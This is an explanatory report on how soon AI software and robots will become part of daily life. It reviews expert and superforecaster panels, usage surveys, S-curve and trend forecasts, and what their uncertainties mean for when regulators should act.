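# How soon AI and robots will be part of daily life, and what that means for the timing of regulation

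## What does it mean for AI to be part of daily life, and how is its spread measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people ordinarily do by thinking, such as understanding language, recognising objects in a picture or planning a route. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most public attention has gone to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. An AI agent goes further than a chatbot by carrying out multi-step tasks, such as booking a trip or buying groceries, with little supervision. An AI companion is a system that people use for friendship, emotional support or a simulated relationship. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all non-physical work, though the exact definition varies between surveys.

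Robots sense their surroundings and act on them physically. Robot vacuum cleaners are a familiar household example. A robotaxi is a taxi that operates without a human driver within a defined area, and a humanoid is a robot shaped roughly like a person, usually with two arms and two legs. Many developers now start from a robot foundation model, which they train on broad data and then adapt to control robots on particular tasks. They hope this will improve transfer, which is a robot's ability to handle objects, rooms or tasks that were not in its training.

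Researchers, banks and governments have forecast when AI and robots will become an ordinary part of life. Lawmakers need these forecasts because rules have a lead time, the period from the first formal proposal to the day the rule becomes binding. A legislature that wants a rule to be binding before a technology is widespread has to start while the spread is still a forecast. It also has to decide what "widespread" means, and people use the word for quite different things.

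### From demonstration to dependence

The path from laboratory to daily life has five stages. The examples below follow one piece of software and one robot along it.

| Stage | Meaning | Software example | Robot example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | What a system can do in a test or demonstration, whether or not anyone uses it | A language model passes the bar exam | A car drives itself across a city on a test run |
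| Products on sale | Ordinary customers can buy or use it | A company sells lawyers a drafting assistant | A company offers driverless rides to the public |
| Adoption | The share of people, households or firms that use it at all | The share of lawyers who used the assistant last month | The share of residents who took a driverless ride last month |
| Intensity of use | How much adopters use it | Hours a week that those lawyers spend with it | The share of those residents' trips that are driverless |
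| Reliance | People or institutions can no longer easily do without it | A law office has stopped hiring juniors and misses deadlines when the assistant is down | Families have sold their cars and cannot get to work when the service stops |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes slightly different stages: when a capability exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. The report points out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since they are predicting different events.

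The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, describe AI's spread in four stages: capabilities, products, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. In a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matched each stage with a way to measure it. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, measure capability. Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without a tool, measure whether a product is useful. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure adaptation. A good result at one stage is weak evidence about the next. A model that passes the bar exam may still be of little help in a law office, because lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions.

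The gaps can be long. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. They also warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since a company can put new software in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once. That argument applies much less to robots, because another copy of a program costs very little, while someone has to build, deliver and repair every additional robot.

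Even in software, a capability can be available long before many people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply with GPT-5, which picks the model automatically, so the product's design had apparently been holding people back.

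The stage a regulator should watch depends on the harm. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should be tied to capability, because a dangerous capability can do damage before many people have it. Labour and education policy can wait for evidence of economic change, which is slower and easier to observe.

### Counting users, hours and dependence

Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether they count daily or weekly use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that 30% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly about two and a half years after its release. Its estimate for daily use, in March 2025, was 7.4%. Both figures fairly describe the same product at roughly the same time, so a writer can make AI look ubiquitous or marginal by choosing between them.

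The word "use" also covers very different activities. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, including those who had software transcribe their dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

Measures of how much people use AI often suggest a smaller role in daily life than adoption rates do. Narayanan's talk cited estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that daily hours vary widely among people who use the tools at work, but it relies on users' recollections, which may be inaccurate. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) avoids this problem by using ChatGPT data from firms. It shows that adopting firms differ in how many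 workers use the system, how much they use it and for which tasks, but it does not measure what the workers produced with it.

Uncertainty about how much people use AI now carries over into forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in future years, and gave them 2% as the current level. A later version of the working paper behind that number put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%, which roughly doubled the starting point even though people had not changed how they worked.

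Reliance is the hardest stage to observe. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) probably has the best available test, which uses the activity logs of AI agents to sort workplace users into stages. Users are in the last stage if taking the tool away would disrupt output. The paper proposes default numerical thresholds, but nobody has yet validated them against real outcomes. Homes and friendships have no comparable logs, and an outage may be the first clear sign of how much people depend on a service.

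### The S-curve and its hidden ceiling

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. It usually follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off at some ceiling. The most common formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of people who use the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling that share eventually approaches. The growth rate r sets how steeply the curve rises. The midpoint t0 is when the share reaches half of K, after which growth slows. The constant e is about 2.718.

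*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021), a study of S-curve forecasts, uses another form of the same curve that makes the reason for its shape easier to see. In this form, the share s grows at the rate r × s × (1 − s/K). While users are few, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with the share doubling at regular intervals of about 0.69/r (the doubling time). As s approaches K, the part in brackets shrinks towards zero and growth dies away because few potential users remain.

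Suppose two technologies have each reached 1% of people, and their use roughly doubles every year at first (r = 0.69). Only one will eventually reach everyone, because the other will never appeal to more than 20% of people.

| Years from now | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 15.4% | 39.3% |
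| 10 | 19.6% | 91.2% |

After two years the difference is 0.4 percentage points, which a survey of 1,000 people couldn't reliably detect because its margin of error at that level is about 1.2 points. By year ten, one is a niche product and the other is close to universal. Early growth is therefore good evidence about r but weak evidence about K.

Real forecasts have a worse problem, because the logistic formula is itself an assumption. Sandberg and colleagues construct curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Before that point, even a forecaster with perfect data could not tell a low ceiling from a high one. Something similar could easily happen with a consumer technology. If the first buyers are enthusiasts who behave differently from everyone else, forecasters can't use their purchases to predict when, or whether, the majority will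 follow.

According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), curve-fitting also often sets the ceiling too low, because fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times that.

An S-curve fitted to early adoption figures can underestimate how many people will eventually use a product. According to figures Epoch AI collected, ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after launch, 110 million in January 2024 and 500 million in April 2025. The counts may not all define a user in the same way, but an S-curve fitted at the start of 2024 would probably have put the ceiling not far above 110 million. The ceiling can also change as a product does. For example, the possible market for a household robot grows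 if its price halves or it becomes able to climb stairs.

### Kinds of forecast

Early data cannot establish the ceiling on adoption, so forecasters have to draw on other sources, such as surveys of experts. A large survey shows how expert opinion is distributed, and repeating a survey shows how opinion changes with events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, surveys experts repeatedly. However, experts can know how a technology works without knowing how fast people will adopt it. Sarma and colleagues add that people who are optimistic about a field may be more likely to enter it.

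Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Murphy and colleagues use the term for those who ranked in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a public forecasting site. They do best on precise questions that will be answered soon. It is much less clear whether their skill carries over to events decades away.

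Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* follows superforecaster Dan Mayland through a question about what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving vehicles. He started from the late 2024 level of 0.27% and judged that it was doubling each year. Three doublings gave him 2.2% for 2027, and six gave 17.3% for 2030. He then considered why he might be wrong. An accident might bring a regulatory backlash, for instance, and even one year without growth would make a large difference to the result.

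Mayland's arithmetic is a trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured rate of change will continue. The method is transparent and usually hard to beat over short periods, but it cannot predict a break in the trend. It also has the same problem with ceilings. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to data on American businesses when nearly 40% of them were paying for AI and projected that about 80% would be by 2028, but it called the fit naive.

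A scenario is a connected story about how events might unfold. *AI 2027*, a widely read example, traces a path from the AI systems of 2025 to very rapid progress driven by AI that does AI research. Scenarios are useful for testing whether a plan would survive a particular future, but not for estimating how likely that future is. Sarma and colleagues compare scenarios to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without agreeing on the odds.

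Banks publish market projections, which they typically calculate by multiplying an expected number of units by an expected price. Their assumptions about costs and production are useful, but the headline figure is usually revenue, which can grow when a few warehouses buy expensive machines, even if nothing changes in people's homes. A bank may also have clients who would benefit from an optimistic projection.

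A government target describes what a government wants to happen. It is decent evidence of where subsidies and permits will go, but it needs to be checked against factory capacity and demand before it is used as a prediction.

### Medians, quartiles and the wording of questions

Most panels report a median forecast, which has half the panel's answers above it and half below, so a few extreme answers barely move it. Quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter, can show either disagreement between experts or each expert's own uncertainty. If a chart shows the 25th percentile of experts' best guesses, a quarter of the experts gave a lower guess. If each expert supplies a personal 25th percentile, that expert thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the outcome will fall below it. In the first LEAP surveys, disagreement and individual uncertainty contributed almost equally to the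 total variation, at 51% and 49%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% (half of 80%) than to 50%, although multiplying a panel's medians gives only an approximation. A system counted as AGI only if it was on the market, outperformed a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A looser definition would presumably have led to an earlier date.

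Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues report on a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". They attribute some of the difference to the time that economic deployment takes. But an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, and 69 years is a long time to attribute to deployment, so many respondents were probably just reacting to the different wording.

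This is why Mayland spent the first part of his work on definitions. He checked what counts as ride-hailing, and whether the engineering body SAE might change its definition of "Level 4", the grade of automation in the question. He also noticed that the starting figure covered only one company, Waymo, while the final count would have to include competitors that might publish less data. For AI companions, LEAP asked what share of adults would say they turn to AI every day for company, emotional support or a simulated relationship. Asking whether they had ever done so would produce a much higher number but measure a much smaller change in how people live.

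Professionals make this mistake too. The first version of the LEAP paper stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description, and the institute later corrected the text. Someone who is quite sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% to the question as asked and close to zero to the question as first reported.

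## What do forecasters expect by 2030 and 2040?

LEAP's median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. The median forecast for adults who use AI every day for company or emotional support is 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. Forecasts for robotaxis differ more. Experts expect them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the public expects 12% and superforecasters expect 8%. The heads of AI companies have predicted much larger changes sooner.

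### How LEAP works

LEAP's 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 20 of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute runs a survey, or wave, roughly every month and plans to continue for at least three years. Waves in 2026 have covered robotics, the economy, security and AI research, and the institute has begun repeating old questions to see whether people have changed their minds.

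Murphy and colleagues listed about 4,000 people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and fewer than one in ten joined the study. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, and people willing to do that may well differ from those who ignored the invitation. The researchers reweighted the answers to match the observable characteristics of everyone on their lists, and the main conclusions didn't change. But reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't record, such as enthusiasm for AI.

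Panelists earn more when their forecasts are accurate, so the scoring has to make honesty the best strategy. One such method is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert believes that an event has a 70% chance. Answering 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% raises the penalty to 0.30, and retreating to 50% raises it to 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of

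(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q. This works well for questions that events will soon settle. It does much less for a forecast about 2040, because the institute can't score it for more than a decade.

Experts' forecasts differ surprisingly little by profession. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 comparisons between types of expert and found a statistically significant difference in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. The large disagreements are mostly between experts in the same profession, so a legislature would probably get a similar median forecast whether it heard only from economists or only from engineers.

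### Work and companionship

In a 40-hour week, 18% of work hours is a little over seven hours per worker. The 4.1% that Murphy and colleagues now use for late 2024 is about an hour and a half. The median expert also gave a 75% chance that the 2030 figure would be at least 9%. The median member of the public expects 10%.

These forecasts are less certain than they look because the experts were given an outdated starting figure of 2%. The 9% figure is more than four times that level, but only about double the revised midpoint and about a third higher than the top of the revised range. If the experts made their forecasts by multiplying the starting figure, the corrected one would have raised their median from 18% to about 37%. If they pictured a plausible workplace in 2030, the correction would have changed nothing. The headline number doesn't show which approach was more common, but the written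 answers might.

Experts expect the share of adults who use AI for companionship every day to grow at a fairly steady pace, from 6% in 2025 to 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040. That is an increase of 1.8 percentage points a year until 2030 and 1.5 a year after that. The forecast lacks the period of rapid growth found in the middle of an S-curve. The experts may think AI companionship appeals to a limited group, or they may be cautious about such a new habit. The measure also relies on self-reports, and some people may not want to admit that they go to a chatbot for comfort.

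In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would affect people's abilities over the next 20 years. It found that 68% of experts, 67% of the public and 51% of superforecasters expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. Experts were generally optimistic about other abilities. Nearly three-quarters of them thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 58% thought it would make people better at making difficult decisions. The public was much less hopeful about both.

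The panel expects daily AI companionship to become five times as common by 2040, and most of its experts think AI will leave people worse at relationships. The relationship question covered AI in general, so the answers don't show that experts blame companions in particular. Even so, the two forecasts together are a stronger reason for early attention than the adoption figure alone.

### Mayland's robotaxi forecast

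Superforecasters and experts usually give similar answers, so the gap on robotaxis is unusual. Dan Mayland's reasoning helps explain the gap. He took the yearly doubling described earlier from a Goldman Sachs analysis and Waymo's figures.

Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he then carried out a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had been wrong and working out why. It might be too low if regulators were permissive and Elon Musk turned large numbers of existing cars into Level 4 taxis almost overnight, or too high if an accident led to a regulatory backlash. He also doubted that the most optimistic projections allowed for the factories, money and permits companies would need.

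The table compares his path with the same path with a one-year pause in growth, here in 2028. The last column uses the experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 and fills in the years between by assuming steady percentage growth.

| Year | Doubling every year | No growth in 2028 | Path through expert medians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2025 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
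| 2027 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| 2028 | 4.3% | 2.2% | 10.2% |
| 2029 | 8.6% | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| 2030 | 17.3% | 8.6% | 20.0% |

Mayland and the median expert almost agree about 2030 but disagree about 2027, for which the expert figure of 7.3% is more than three times his. To match the expert figures, robotaxis' share would have to triple every year from 2024 to 2027, then grow by only about 40% a year to reach 20% in 2030. Mayland suspected the experts assumed that rapid progress in AI would lead to equally rapid deployment. He thought deployment would be slower because companies have to expand city by city and deal with each set of rules.

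Just one year without growth is enough to lower his 2030 figure to 8.6%, close to the median superforecaster's 8%, though that doesn't prove that superforecasters had a pause in mind. The ceiling matters less over this period. If the same early growth followed a logistic curve towards 100% of trips, the 2030 figure would be 14.8%.

Regulators should be careful about using this forecast to decide when to act, because their own decisions are one of its main inputs. A city that postpones permits because it expects robotaxis to be years away would help delay their arrival.

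### How important will AI be by 2040?

For a broader judgement, LEAP uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change comparable to the rise of humans.

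In Wave 8, the average expert gave a 35% chance that AI would be at Level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of Level 9 and an 11% chance of Level 10. These add up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, up from 63% in the first wave. Factories took decades to get much out of electricity, so the average expert thinks AI will probably have its effect considerably faster.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the answers that the same people gave nine months apart. Experts' average expected level rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. Larger individual changes partly cancelled out in these averages, as 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. The share of experts who thought Level 8 the most likely outcome grew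 more sharply, from 38% to 53%, but even a slight change of mind can switch someone's most likely level.

In the same wave, the experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, their medians imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, at 2047. These forecasts are for when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it does.

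A 20% chance of AGI by 2039 is far below the 70% chance that AI will have an impact as large as electricity's by 2040. Much of the change experts expect must therefore come from systems that fall short of AGI. LEAP's definition of AGI also covers only non-physical tasks, so AGI could arrive while robots still can't reliably handle chores such as clearing a table.

### The disputed scenarios

In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer treatments. Critics objected both to the scenarios and to how the institute reported the answers.

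Even in the slow-progress scenario, by 2030 AI would be able to handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It would plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent, and robots would make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes. No scenario described slower progress, but one of the researchers replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The scenarios described what the technology could do, whether or not anyone used it, and some respondents thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

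The objection looks weaker for software than it did in 2025. By May 2026, the evaluation group METR had measured an 80% success rate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on software tasks that take a person about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The objection doesn't look weaker for household robots, and it was a mistake to put them in the same scenario as software. Someone who reasonably expected software to advance quickly and robots slowly had to choose a scenario that contradicted one of those expectations.

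The reporting error described earlier was to treat the panelists' average predictions of how a 2030 vote would split, 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", as probabilities. An expert might see a 51% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 49% chance of no progress. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 51%, but the most likely share is 100%, and the expert could sensibly give either answer. Someone who is almost certain that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" also gives the same answer as someone who thinks 30% is barely more likely than not.

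The institute chose the odd wording because no official statistic will ever settle whether progress was "rapid", but a later vote by the panel gives it a result it can use to score and pay forecasters. It corrected both its report and its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after the blogger titotal pointed out the problem. The blogger then set out the mistake in full in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). The question gives no usable probability of rapid progress, so quoting a 23% chance repeats the error.

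### Dates for household robots

Other forecasts suggest that the robots in LEAP's slow scenario were ambitious. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have predicted that household robots able to do various chores will arrive in mid-2032. A comment on titotal's post cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, who thought that a general-purpose humanoid for household chores needed about another decade of technical progress.

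Cheaper hardware may come sooner. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning…*, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for less than $20,000. A robot could meet these conditions and still be unable to cope with an ordinary kitchen. Several robots already cost less than $20,000, so the forecast mostly depends on what counts as "general-purpose" and "learning".

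The most extreme forecast comes from the chief executive of Neura Robotics, who predicted in Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* that robots would take over every physical task within two to five years. Jonas expects household chores alone to take a decade, a gap too large to come from slightly different readings of the same evidence. Neura has robots to sell, and "every physical task" would include plumbing, surgery and childcare.

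### Harm, restrictions and dependence

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, experts see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, which implies overall chances of roughly 15% and 31%. Panelists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

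Experts expect governments to act sooner than that. They gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Those who expected early action took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought that such voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

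On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This didn't count as a restriction on release because the models were already out. A government can evidently act quickly when it is worried about a capability, but the forecast doesn't cover slower work such as setting rules for AI companions or household robots.

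People can also be harmed by AI they have never used. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime. The median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, partly because AI makes impersonation and personalised fraud easier. An adoption survey would not measure this harm, because it is the criminals who adopt the technology.

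Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. One question, which comes close to a forecast of reliance, was how much money the average American chatbot user would want to give up AI for a month. The median expert's answer was about $450 in 2026, or $5,400 a year. In experiments in 2019, people wanted an average of $3,648 a year to give up digital maps, $8,414 for email and $17,530 for search engines. The methods differ, but the experts' figure already places chatbots between maps and email.

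If progress is rapid, experts expect the figure to reach $1,500 a month in 2030, about the same as for search engines. The average depends heavily on a minority of users who would demand enormous sums. Several panelists expected the average to fall as more casual users joined, so it could drop even as more people came to depend on AI.

The panel doesn't expect any of this to make people much happier. Global life satisfaction was 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, even if AI progresses rapidly. Forecasters noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely changed the global figure either.

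### Company leaders' dates

The Forecasting Research Institute compared its panel's forecasts with public predictions by the heads of leading AI companies.

| Who | When | Prediction | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, xAI and Tesla | December 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single person | End of 2025 |
| Elon Musk | December 2024 | AI more intelligent than all people combined, with a chance of about 100% | 2030 |
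| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, probably | Before the end of Donald Trump's second term (January 2029) |
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | One to five years |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something that could reasonably be called AGI | Five to ten years, perhaps nearer five |

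Most of these predictions are about capability. Even if they all came true, a regulator could not use them to work out how many people will use AI at home or how soon a robot will be able to cook. Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035 is closer to the LEAP experts' lower quartile for AGI, 2039, than the usual contrast between company leaders and outside experts suggests.

The disagreement is clearest on jobs. In August 2025, Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by then, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. So the experts expected AI to slow hiring, but not to cause unemployment on the scale Amodei described.

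Company leaders know about unreleased systems, but they also benefit when investors and customers believe that great changes are close. Even so, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI capability with 18 months of progress and found company leaders only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters were among the most over-cautious. This is a good reason to take the leaders' dates for software seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust Musk's forecast for the replacement of every job. That would require robots as well as software, and employers would have to reorganise around both.

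### Elon University's canvassings and China's targets

In 2025, Elon University in North Carolina asked technology experts about life in 2035. About six in ten of the roughly 300 who answered expected AI to change human behaviour deeply or fundamentally by then. When the university canvassed experts again in 2026, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role within ten years.

Both samples were opt-in, so the percentages describe the people who chose to reply, not experts in general. LEAP is also affected by people declining to take part, but it starts from a defined list and weights the answers. The wording is a bigger weakness, because someone who expects AI to draft most office documents and someone who expects humanoids in most homes would both agree that AI will have a "significantly larger role". The 82% is decent evidence that few respondents expected AI to stall, but it doesn't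 help in choosing between 2028 and 2035 as the date for a rule.

China's government has been much more specific. In its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, the State Council set targets of more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for a category that includes AI agents and a new generation of smart devices. Taken at face value, these targets make the LEAP forecasts look low, but LEAP mostly asked about hours of work and daily habits in the United States, whereas penetration is at best a measure of adoption. If officials count every new phone with a built-in assistant, including those whose owners never open it, ordinary phone replacement could take China most of the way to 90%.

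## How fast has AI software spread so far?

By the second quarter of 2026, 61.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week, and that it assisted with 6.3% of all work hours.

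The numbers on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run every quarter. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), about 5,000 people answer each round online. They volunteered for a commercial panel, so the economists weight the answers to match the population. The survey's results agree closely with government figures on employment, hours and earnings. Its ChatGPT figures also agree with a survey that picks people at random from postal addresses and includes people without internet access.

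### Weekly and daily users

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February. Of these adults, 51% never used chatbots, 25% used them several times a week or less, and 24% used them every day, including the 4% of all adults who used them "almost constantly" (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*).

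Pew's total of 49% is about nine points below the Real-Time Population Survey's 57.9% for the same quarter. Most of the gap arises because Pew included people over 64 and the other survey did not. People over 64 make up a little under a quarter of American adults, and roughly three-quarters of them never use chatbots. Pew's total therefore implies that about 56% of younger adults use chatbots, which is close to the other survey's figure.

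Daily use also falls with age, but only after 50. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*, 31% of adults under 30 use chatbots daily, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 49 and 7% of those 65 and over.

Other polls are harder to reconcile. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a February survey by the polling firm SSRS, which found that 52% of Americans used AI platforms every week. That is higher than Pew's figure for people who use chatbots at all, which should include weekly users. SSRS (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults, so sampling error alone could account for a difference of three points. Respondents may also have counted more products as "AI platforms" than as "chatbots".

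People often encounter AI without opening a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that about 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Nearly 40% thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 16% used chatbots that often.

About 21% of people who don't use chatbots, or 11% of all adults, told Pew they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If they all did, growth would be close to the recent pace. The share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in the past year, though Pew changed the question slightly. Roughly seven in ten non-users, or 36% of all adults, thought they were unlikely to start. If they never do, chatbot use will level off at around 64% of adults. But people are answering about the products they know, and they might end up using a chatbot anyway if it is built into a phone or a doctor's booking system.

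The best-known worldwide count is OpenAI's own. The company had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced in July that it had passed 1 billion active users, according to CTV News. By early November ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months before, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Epoch AI's figure for April 2025 was 500 million, so the number has doubled about every 15 months. If every account belonged to a different person, 1.2 billion users would be one person in seven worldwide.

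Far fewer people pay for ChatGPT than use it. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, put paying users at just over 100 million in December, about one in twelve weekly users.

### Workers and work hours

Three large surveys have measured how many Americans use AI at work. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* and The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) report the results. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gives the Real-Time Population Survey's figures for November 2025.

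| Survey | What counts as use | Share of workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, February 2026 | At least a few times a year | 50% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | A few times a week or more | 28% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Daily | 13% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Uses chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Any use for the job | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | At least once last week | 35% |
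| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Daily last week | 12% |

The surveys found nearly the same share of daily users, 12% or 13%. Their figures for occasional users differ more, because someone who has asked a chatbot a single question may or may not answer yes to "do you use AI?"

The share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the increase came from new users. The number of weekly users grew by 39% over roughly that period and assisted hours by 54%, so assisted hours per user grew by only about 10%. The average weekly user now works with AI for around 16% of the working week, or a little over six hours out of 40.

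Workers estimated that the tools saved 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.6%. That is 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. The economists get this figure by asking users to imagine last week without AI and estimate how many extra hours the same work would have taken. Most people have never made this comparison, so the answers are rough.

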